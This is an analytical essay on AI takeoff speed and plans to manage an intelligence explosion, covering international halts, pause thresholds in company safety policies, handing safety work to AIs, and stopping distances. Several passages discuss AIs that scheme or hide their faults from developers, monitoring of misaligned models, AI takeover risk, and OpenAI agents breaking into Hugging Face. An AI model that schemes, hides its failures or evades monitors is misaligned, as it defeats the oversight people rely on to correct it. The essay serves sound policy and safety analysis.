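In November 2026 Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan revised this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation, STABL. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects. The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff and hardly discussed recursive self-improvement, but the first question on STABL's research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. That essay also held that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions, but Kapoor and colleagues now say that adapting to advanced AI will take dramatic institutional change. They want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks, with alignment as only one of several defences.

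They also want to remove some of the obstacles that slow AI's benefits. AI might discover drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether researchers could test drugs faster, perhaps partly by computer simulation. That seems sensible for medicine, but society has more time to build its defences when AI's effects arrive slowly, and removing obstacles shortens that time. It would be safer to speed up defences such as software patches and vaccine trials first.

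Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful if companies develop and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade. Strong AGI here means AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans. They made this concession in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement with three *AI 2027* authors that *Asterisk* published in November 2025. Those three agreed in return that AI is broadly a normal technology until companies develop and deploy strong AGI.

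All five also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That forecast already looks wrong, at least if mathematics counts, since an OpenAI model has disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The mistake suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor could also be surprised by strong AGI, although it doesn't refute the prediction of slow effects, because it is about capabilities.

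AI's performance on open-ended research might give an earlier warning. When Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt such research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test with newer models. If the agents start to succeed, that will be a much harder test of the external obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. The two admitted in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

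Much of their programme would still apply if they were wrong about the pace. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the original essay (2025) divides the essay's resilience measures into four groups, and only one assumes that AI stays under human control. Another contains measures that help whatever path AI takes. The joint statement lists policies that both sides support, including independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a ban on giving present AI systems control over critical infrastructure. Both sides want governments to watch for an intelligence explosion that a company keeps secret.

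These defences would be worth having in a fast takeoff, but most take a long time to build. They need laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. In its latest update, the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. If that forecast is right, few hospitals or power grids will be much better protected by then than they are now.

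## What do plans that expect an intelligence explosion rely on?

Developers who expect an intelligence explosion can't count on fixing faults as they appear. In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked Daniel Kokotajlo why companies couldn't keep learning from incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. He answered that a capable but misaligned AI might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them. He also expects methods to change several times on the way to superintelligence, and thinks developers will probably have to stop and redo some of their work each time. Four repairs of three months each would take a year, during which a rival's software would double four times in the simple model of an explosion with r at 1.5.

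Such plans therefore depend much more on what people set up before the explosion starts. Some people want governments to prevent the explosion, by agreement or by threat, while others plan for what to do if nobody prevents it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its forecast, *AI 2027*, with *AI 2040*, which describes year by year what the group thinks the United States and China should do. In this scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 by default, and in 2040 under Plan A, the group's preferred course. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but thinks they can slow it down until the world is ready.

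Plan A starts with a deal that neither side has to take on trust. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the steps in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is fairly easy because only a few companies design or make them. Most existing chips are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and the governments trace the rest through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The governments then move the chips into data centres that both sides can inspect, where devices show each side what the other's chips are doing. Alexander thinks these devices would take one or two years to get ready. Kokotajlo expects the first ones to cost less than $10 billion in total, and later ones to add at most 1 per cent to the price of a new data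 centre.

The deal bans runaway intelligence explosions but lets companies keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling, which both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s, the countries stop raising it when AI matches the top human experts, roughly the minimum capability AI would need to take over safety research from humans. Until that research succeeds, safety depends mainly on secure data centres and constant monitoring, which should work even if the AIs are misaligned. If these safeguards turn out to fail before AI reaches expert level, the AI Futures Project would stop at a lower capability.

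Plan A therefore slows progress first, to make learning from deployment possible again. If the deal stretched the doubling time of capability from a month to a year, capability would grow 1.2-fold during a three-month repair instead of eightfold. The public would also have years of experience with expert-level AI before anyone built anything stronger. Outside researchers could help find faults because the plan includes "total research transparency". As the forum post *total research transparency would be nice* describes it, anyone could see nearly everything a company's AI researchers see, and run the same experiments. The two governments could then agree to ban research that worried them.

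The deal can begin before developers have solved alignment, but it first needs monitoring equipment, a list of where the chips are, and two governments that want the deal. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment even in ten years, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do it in a few years.

That preparation may already be late. In July Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but in the group's later update, Lifland and colleagues expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 unless developers slow down. Devices that still need two years of work would not be ready by then. The politics might take even longer. One reader of the announcement pointed out that American leaders would see no reason for the deal unless they accepted by 2028 that they are in a race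 to superintelligence with China. If they did accept it, they might prefer to take over the AI companies. The group puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks there would be about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it happened.

### How reversible would Plan A be?

A slowdown creates its own danger if companies keep building data centres during it. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed after some years, the race would restart with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, and the intelligence explosion would be even faster. Under Plan A, if the deal broke down, the two sides would therefore destroy the data centres built since it began. They would build some of these in places like Mongolia, where a rival could easily bomb them.

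This threat might be hard to carry out by then. In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and a citizens' dividend linked to the growth of computing power supports everyone else. Destroying the data centres would destroy much of the economy that pays for the dividend, so a government might well prefer to let its rival cheat a little. One commenter also objected that publishing research can't be reversed, because people will still know the algorithms.

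If AI progress turned out to be gradual, the deal would have been mostly unnecessary. Alexander writes that if AI were only going to produce a few clever inventions in the 2040s, he would be wrong about everything and none of this would matter much. That seems to underestimate the harm, because Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown, and investors wouldn't know when or whether it would end. One commenter guessed that the resulting fall in the stock market would be 30 to 50 per cent as large as if governments dismantled the whole chip industry. After the shutdown, though, a ceiling that AI was nowhere near reaching would do little harm, apart from the inspections and the companies' loss of trade secrets.

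### Would better algorithms defeat the deal?

The most serious technical objection is that research on more efficient algorithms would continue. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement expects someone to discover and publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make inspecting large data centres useless. The commenter would rather punish researchers who share their discoveries.

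The AI Futures Project replied that it wants most progress to come from computing power, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy. Publishing every discovery would help, because companies have less reason to pay for research that their rivals get for free. The group accepts that some algorithmic progress would remain, partly because alignment research produces it as a side effect. Its model includes this progress. According to another commenter, a member of the group has since agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

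How well would regulation have to work? Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability normally falls threefold a year, which is at the low end of the estimate by Genewein and colleagues. Here is what would happen over a ten-year deal:

| Pace of algorithmic progress | Fall in the compute needed after ten years |
|---|---|
| Normal | 59,000-fold |
| Half | 240-fold |
| A quarter | 16-fold |

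One critic doubts that regulators could do better than half. He imagines an Indian company that publishes a harmless-looking paper about training data. Academics slowly notice that the company's model has become smarter. By the time the American regulator understands why, companies in several countries have copied the method, and no government wants a diplomatic crisis over such a small change.

The AI Futures Project's scenario assumes that a secret Chinese project has chips equivalent to about 500,000 Nvidia H100s. If algorithms improved at half the normal pace, after ten years these chips could do what would have taken about 120 million H100s at the start. In the scenario, all AI research worldwide uses about 100 million H100s at the start of 2029. The comparison is crude because many algorithmic improvements only work at large scale. But it suggests that a deal of this kind would become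 dangerous after about a decade, which is close to the group's estimate of how long a hidden project would need.

So the objection limits how long Plan A can work, but doesn't defeat it. If alignment took 20 years, the two governments would need much better ways to find hidden projects. The group hopes AI will provide them, for example through reliable lie detectors.

Another commenter would avoid the problem by destroying the factories that make advanced chips, along with many of the chips. The commenter thinks that if the deal then failed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AI again. The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that a small number of hidden chips would give their owner a much larger advantage if nobody else had any.

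### MIRI's halt

MIRI would stop progress well before AI can do the safety research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt that the United States and China would lead and eventually extend to all countries. They think the United States would gain only about six months by stopping alone, and that both countries together would gain perhaps two years before someone else caught up. Their limits depend on how many operations a training run uses:

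| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed freely |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download in 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

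Scher and colleagues would also ban research on more capable general AI, because limits on training would soon stop working without such a ban. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a training run at the upper limit would match one of 10^26 operations in just over four years. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026. A single discovery could also shorten this time considerably. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, made training 7.2 times as efficient, which is about two years of normal progress.

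A ban on research answers the objection to Plan A more directly than a limit on chips does, but it is harder to check. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and spies. Their ban would exempt narrow uses of AI such as self-driving cars.

The halt requires chip tracking and inspections but no solution to alignment. It also has to start early, because once an AI exists that could cause a catastrophe or automate most AI research, governments must control how people run it as well as limit training. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to avoid such intrusive controls, and thought it would work if governments adopted it in late 2025. METR has since found that AI is probably already speeding up Anthropic's research considerably,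 so an agreement signed now might also have to restrict the use of some existing models.

During the halt, researchers would keep learning from existing AI, and governments could learn to verify the agreement by introducing it in stages. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. It is unclear how researchers could reach that point without stronger models to test their methods on. Yudkowsky's argument that lessons from weak AI won't be good enough for the first critical try applies here. A long halt would give people more time to think, but they would not have the intermediate systems that gradualists want to learn from.

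Plan A would let people study those systems and use them for alignment research. Scher and colleagues consider relying on that research an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs that seem able to help may be too weak to solve the problem, and stronger ones may be too dangerous to use.

The halt would sacrifice more than Plan A if progress turned out to be gradual. People might wait decades for medicines and other benefits from AI systems whose faults developers could have corrected as they went along. Scher and colleagues also expect losses for industry and financial markets, the end of America's technological lead, and some risk that governments would abuse their new powers. They would accept all this to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. Their case doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion, because misaligned superintelligence could be just as deadly if it arrived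 slowly. But slow progress would make it easier to halt development later, with better evidence.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rival states stop one another from making a bid for superintelligence. They don't think voluntary pauses by companies can end the race between states.

A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would have good reason to stop that rival, which might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate the world. Other states could hack the project to spoil its training runs or, at the extreme, bomb its data centres. If every state expects this response, none should try to reach superintelligence first. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the threat of mutual destruction that has helped to prevent nuclear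 war, and think it already describes the AI superpowers' situation.

To keep the threat stable, each state would need spies or inspectors who can tell how far its rivals have got, and cyberweapons that work against those rivals' data centres. It would also have to make clear which actions would lead to which response. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to track AI chips and protect powerful models from theft, to keep both away from terrorists.

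A software-only explosion would be especially hard to deter, because it needs no new data centre that a satellite could see. It might not show in a company's public models either. A rival that waited to be sure it was happening might have only months left to decide and attack. The strategy also makes conflicting demands on companies' security, which has to keep thieves out but leave rival states able to get in and do damage.

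Companies could release AI below the level that provokes an attack and correct it as they do now. But states can't safely find that level by trial and error, because misjudging it could start a war. Deterrence also doesn't provide a way to align a superintelligence, so it mainly gives other plans more time.

This plan might be the most dangerous of all if progress is gradual. No single step would clearly count as a bid for dominance, so a state might keep putting off an attack until it was too late, or attack a project that was never going to cause an intelligence explosion. Some of the preparation would still be useful, including domestic chip factories and better protection against terrorists.

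Plan A also relies on the threat of destroying data centres. Hendrycks pointed out the similarity to earlier work in a comment on the announcement, and the AI Futures Project agreed to credit that work. However, Plan A's threat is part of a treaty, so both sides would know beforehand which data centres they would lose and why. This should make a mistaken attack less likely.

### Handing safety work to AI

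Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* is mainly a plan for a company that has almost run out of time. The company would let AIs do virtually all the work of building and aligning their successors, dealing with outside threats and making strategic decisions. It would use AIs only slightly more capable than this work requires, probably no more capable than top human experts.

Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, which means pretending to share people's aims while pursuing their own. They are also easier to oversee and would find it harder to seize power. Redwood Research doesn't think the company would lose much speed by choosing weaker AIs, because expert-level AIs might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. The weaker AIs could also decide later whether it was safe to hand over to smarter ones.

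The first AIs wouldn't have to be perfectly aligned as long as each generation made the next more trustworthy. If every generation removed half the faults it inherited, about a thousandth would remain after ten generations, whereas if each added a tenth more, the number of faults would grow to 2.6 times what it was at the start. Redwood Research uses the term "Basin of Good Deference" for the starting conditions that would lead to improvement. It is fairly confident that something like this exists, but not confident about how hard it is to reach.

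The company needs strong evidence before the handover that its AIs aren't scheming, because a schemer could pass all its other tests. Redwood Research says getting this evidence is a large part of the difficulty, but mostly assumes that someone has solved the problem. The AIs also have to be good at work that nobody can easily check, such as judging a new argument or choosing a strategy. Before the handover, the company can still learn a lot by improving its AIs through repeated tests, using them under supervision, and trusting them with one kind of task before another. After a full handover, the AIs do most of the learning, and people probably couldn't take back control if they had misjudged the AIs.

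Redwood Research guesses that AIs with a good start would have a better than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead over competitors, such as one month. This estimate excludes the risk of a bad start. Redwood Research says that handing over in a rush "poses huge risks" and that it would much rather have more time.

Using the weakest suitable AI is sensible, but even that AI might be very dangerous. If AI remains much better at coding than at tasks that need judgement, a system whose judgement is barely good enough for the handover could be far better than any human at hacking. Redwood Research recognises this problem and suggests giving AIs extra training in the skills they lack, so that a less powerful system would be enough.

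Plan A's alignment roadmap applies a similar approach to a world without a deal, in which a responsible company is between one and 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company prepares until AI has roughly tripled the work its researchers can do. It then improves its safeguards while building stronger models, and pauses when the models are just capable enough to take over. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy, but saves some for the AIs to use after the handover. Even so, the roadmap describes an AI takeover as arguably the most likely outcome. If Cotra is right that AI has made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, the time to prepare has already ended there.

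Gradual progress would remove most of the reasons for a rushed handover. A company could keep people in charge for longer and hand over tasks one at a time, and its tests of the AIs' judgement would still be useful. It would be a serious mistake to give up control for good in expectation of an explosion that wasn't coming. But Redwood Research also worries about companies that put off the handover because it sounds frightening, yet keep building more powerful AI. These companies could end up depending on systems much harder to trust than the ones they were afraid to put in charge.

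## What would trigger a pause, and would it come in time?

Most of these plans need someone to recognise that AI is about to become too dangerous, and to stop in time. A pause trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that obliges a developer or government to stop or restrict development or use once AI meets it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI that speeds up or takes over AI research, but only OpenAI clearly promises to halt:

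| Company | What it measures | Who decides | What must follow | Pace it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, or could replace all research staff | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Work on security, monitoring and alignment, with public reports | Slow enough for a report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | Whether AI is a superhuman research scientist, or has made progress five times as fast for several months | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | A halt until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Slow enough to survive several months at five times the old speed |
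| Google DeepMind | Whether AI has substantially accelerated progress, or could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or risky internal use | Slow enough for one test to give warning before the next |

### How the thresholds work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is AI that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

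Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, it would now have to grow 81-fold. This is much harder than making researchers twice as productive, since Cotra estimates that doubling the pace takes roughly a tenfold speed-up in their work.

In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to meet. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI has kept it level, then AI is doubling the pace. This doesn't count towards the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling out. Anthropic wants to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

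OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company still called it the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026), but it has since begun to revise it. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. For self-improvement, Critical means fully automated AI research. The early sign is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The late sign is that models improve by a generation, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

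The late sign would come very late, because OpenAI could be sure of it only after three months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, the equivalent of 15 months at the 2024 pace. The early sign would be much more useful if people could agree on what it looks like. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticizes OpenAI for not saying how a superhuman research scientist differs from today's models, which are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It also points out that self-improvement was the only risk category in which no outside evaluator tested GPT-5.5.

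There is also some doubt about who does the testing inside OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Whoever makes that judgment will be assessing a project that the company badly wants to succeed. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* gives the company's first goal as building an automated AI researcher while finding ways to keep people in the self-improvement loop. An automated researcher needn't be superhuman, so OpenAI could build one without crossing its red line, but it might then be close to crossing it.

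Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, without quantifying "substantially", and a higher one for AI that could automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. For the higher threshold, DeepMind recommends security at level 4 of the five-level scale from RAND, a research institute, but stresses that the whole field would have to adopt that level of security.

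DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases such a model or uses it internally in high-risk ways, but not for "further development". If DeepMind's security is adequate, it can therefore train a stronger model before making a safety case for the current one. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

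DeepMind deals with speed more directly than the other two companies. It sets an alert below each threshold, at a level chosen to give warning before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, DeepMind may test more often or lower the alert level. This approach suits a company that expects continuous progress, but it works only if DeepMind notices the acceleration in time.

### Anthropic's threshold, the first live test

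Anthropic disclosed the result of the first real test of its threshold in the paperwork for its share offering. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that it had missed one in the past and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold.

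Three days later, METR published its estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had therefore already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in the third version that Zinner compares, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had seen from its current models.

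The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

It is less clear when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In August it had reported an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR's reviewers, who had seen the private version of that report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. They thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. METR's later measurement had an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8, far wider than the gap between 1.97 and 2, and no benchmark could have settled the matter.

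Cotra's short version of the test leaves out the condition that the trend should lead to even greater acceleration, but she argues in the same essay that this acceleration could compound very rapidly. She seems to have been right about the threshold, since the policy counts both expected and observed progress. It is still unclear whether the observed pace had already doubled.

The best feature of Anthropic's threshold is that it counts expected acceleration, because by the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is already months old. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, and according to Zinner, METR's redacted material includes forecasts for future models.

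### What the policy required

Anthropic's policy now calls for a lot of work:

- ambitious research on security against the world's best-resourced attackers
- complete records of all critical AI development, which AI searches for threats from staff or from AI itself
- systematic tests of alignment
- an internal team that is better at breaking the company's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to try
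- public reports on all of this, with at least one external reviewer

Some of this was under way before the announcement. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company reached its goal for testing safeguards, almost three months early. But the last risk report came out in August, so the policy allows the next one to come as late as February.

None of these measures is a pause, though Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, did include one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace of development.

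Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and good evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that crosses the threshold. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic doesn't yet match. Neither condition seems to hold now, since several companies are close together and none has solved alignment. In any other situation, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

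The policy also recommends a standard for the whole industry at this point. Each developer would have to make a strong argument that no state hacker or malicious insider, including its own chief executive, could use its AI to cause a catastrophe, and that the AI itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic says it can't commit to this standard on its own.

The announcement has so far had no visible effect on the pace of Anthropic's research. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but asks for laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

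Anthropic also has strong reasons not to slow down alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's first filing as saying that closing the loop of self-improvement is the core of its business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, investors bought shares in a company that says it needs the process its threshold is meant to catch. The threshold gave a reasonably early warning, but it has not made Anthropic slow down.

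### A trigger that did restrict work

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the company might already have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its own framework. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

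OpenAI acted sooner on its next model, Astra. On 7 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model, and it added restrictions without waiting for proof. In mid-August, the company reported that many training and testing jobs involving Astra were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems. On 1 September, 25 days after the first finding, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had met the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards for its release.

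This is how a trigger should work, because the burden of proof was on those who wanted to continue. But it is hard to tell how much the threshold contributed to the slowdown, since OpenAI also cited the break-in as a reason. Having accidentally attacked another organisation, OpenAI had good reason to be careful whatever its framework required.

### Stopping distance

A trigger has to leave enough time to stop. Suppose AI becomes catastrophically dangerous three doublings of capability after the trigger. People would have twelve months to act if capability doubles every four months, but only three months if it doubles every month.

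To see whether that is enough, here are some real figures for the steps in between:

| Step | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | METR's study of Anthropic | 2.5 months |
| Decide | The time Anthropic gives outside reviewers to comment on a risk report | 1 month |
| Act | Christiano's lower estimate for making an AI company secure | 6 months |

Together these take nine and a half months. If AI's capability doubles every four months, the company finishes when AI is about five times as capable as it was at the trigger, two and a half months before the danger point. If it doubles every month, AI passes the danger point two weeks before anyone has decided what to do.

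OpenAI can stop a model's output in its research systems within 35 seconds of the order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). That speed helps greatly once someone gives the order, but in the fast case the order comes too late.

The example is also generous in assuming that every doubling takes the same time. If the first takes four months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before, as in the intelligence explosion with r at 1.5, people have 9.7 months and finish with less than a week to spare. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, they have only seven months.

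The trigger could be set earlier, but if capabilities doubled every month, nine and a half months of warning would mean pausing when AI was about 700 times less capable than the dangerous level. Hardly anyone would accept a pause at that point, because the systems would look harmless.

Faster measurement is more realistic. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees. If they were already inside when progress sped up, measuring and deciding might take a month. With monthly doublings, that would leave two months, which is plenty of time to stop but not enough to make the company secure, so it would have to stay stopped while it caught up on security.

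Frequent testing can leave too little time to improve the tests. For this reason, in 2024 Anthropic raised the time limit between full assessments of its models from three months' worth of improvements to six. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer, saying that the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. If capability doubled every month, it would grow 64-fold between assessments six months apart.

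The distance of three doublings is an assumption. Nobody knows how far beyond any of these thresholds the danger lies, and capability is getting harder to measure. Still, the example shows that a company can't judge whether its trigger is early enough without forecasting how fast AI will be improving when the trigger goes off.

### Should a pause wait for a failed safety case?

Under many proposals, a failed safety case would trigger a pause. A company would have to convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. If it couldn't, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. Westover (2026) argues against relying on this approach in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, an essay for the AI Futures Project.

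Westover's first objection is that such a rule would block only dangerous deployments. If a company's security is poor, spies could steal its methods and build a dangerous model even if the company never does. The rule might also stop companies too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be weaker than expected. In the stopping-distance example, this would mean planning for six months of security work that turns out to take twelve.

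A promise to stop later is also hard for rivals to believe. A company that slows down now makes a sacrifice, which shows that it is serious and makes it easier for others to follow. If everyone waits for the danger to become obvious, governments may not have time to reach an agreement. The rule could also discourage companies from releasing models or running risky tests on them, since both could produce evidence that forces a halt. The public would then know less about what AI can do.

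Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects companies to continue dangerous development with official approval. He also worries that auditors might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety.

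METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how hard it would be to decide whether to pause. The reviewers found the report inadequate but thought the risk was low because the models' capabilities were limited, so it isn't obvious whether auditors with the power to halt development should have done so. As models improve, limited capability will no longer be a reason to consider them low-risk, and the case for their safety will depend more on its weaker parts.

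A narrower test might be easier to judge. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first shared check to test how well people can monitor a model. Auditors could plant known misbehaviour and count how much of it the monitors catch. But OpenAI hasn't proposed a pass mark, and a high score wouldn't prove that the monitors could catch kinds of misbehaviour nobody had thought to plant.

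The best reply to Westover is that a fixed early stop gives up evidence and benefits. A company that stops before its models are dangerous can't learn how stronger ones behave, and patients wait longer for any medicines those models would have helped discover. If the danger lay ten doublings beyond the trigger, and each doubling took four months, stopping at the trigger would give up more than three years of progress that might have been safe. Amodei adds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

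Westover concedes that waiting for safety cases could cause too long a pause, and that it may be better to continue until AI can help secure companies' systems, and pause then. But he thinks the attack on Hugging Face and the companies' embarrassing security failures are already enough evidence that continuing at full speed is unsafe. He also thinks America's lead of several months over China is larger than it looks, because Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress.

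The reply is strongest against a complete, open-ended halt and weaker against the mildest of Westover's temporary measures, a ban on using models less than six months old for AI research. Customers could still use new models for everything else, so the public would keep most of the benefits and developers would keep learning from deployment. The main loss would be AI's help with research, including some safety research, because that work is often hard to separate from capabilities research.

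A limit on speed would also make safety cases more useful. Westover wants risk assessment to inform the pace of AI, and auditors could use it to decide when to relax a limit already in force, much as the ceiling in Plan A rises in steps. If auditors needed an extra month to decide, the delay would slow progress somewhat, but AI wouldn't double in capability in the meantime.

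## Is takeoff speed fixed, or does strategy set it?

A pause trigger that comes too late in a fast takeoff can come in time in a slower one, so it matters how much people can control the speed. They can't control how much harder each software improvement is to find than the last, how much extra chips speed up research, or the physical limits of those chips. But they do decide how much computing power goes to capability research, how many chips to buy, whether to use the newest model to help build the next, what to share with rivals, and how much safety work to do before each step.

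Some of these choices matter much more than others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, extends the earlier takeoff model to competing labs. At full speed, a lab puts half its compute into capability research and completes the climb from the Automated Coder in 18 months. The model's equation gives these times if the lab changes something at the start:

| Change | Length of the climb |
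|---|---|
| None | 18 months |
| Half as much compute for capability research | 22 months |
| No model newer than the Automated Coder helps with the research | 30 months |
| No new chips | 32 months |
| All three | 9.5 years |

Halving research compute achieves little because it slows research by only 30 per cent, and new chips soon make up for the loss. The three changes together add about eight years, far more than the two and a half years they add separately, because the lab can no longer compensate for one restriction with something else.

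Takeoff speed still depends partly on facts that nobody can choose. If AI at the top of the scale did research 100 times as fast as the Automated Coder, instead of ten times, the climb at full speed would take only 12 months. But this would not affect a lab that kept its newer models out of research.

### How racing shortens takeoff

A lab with rivals may go faster than it would like. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the original model of this problem. In a simple version, each team has a skill between 0 and 1 and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first, and the chance of disaster is one minus that team's safety. A team gets one point for building AI safely and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds safely, the team's reward is smaller the greater the enmity between them,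 falling to zero at full enmity.

Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's skill, and one is ahead by 0.3. The weaker team will give up all its precautions to win, so the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.3 and still win, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If each team valued a rival's safe success half as much as its own, the weaker team would have less reason to give up precautions, and the leader could raise its safety to 0.6.

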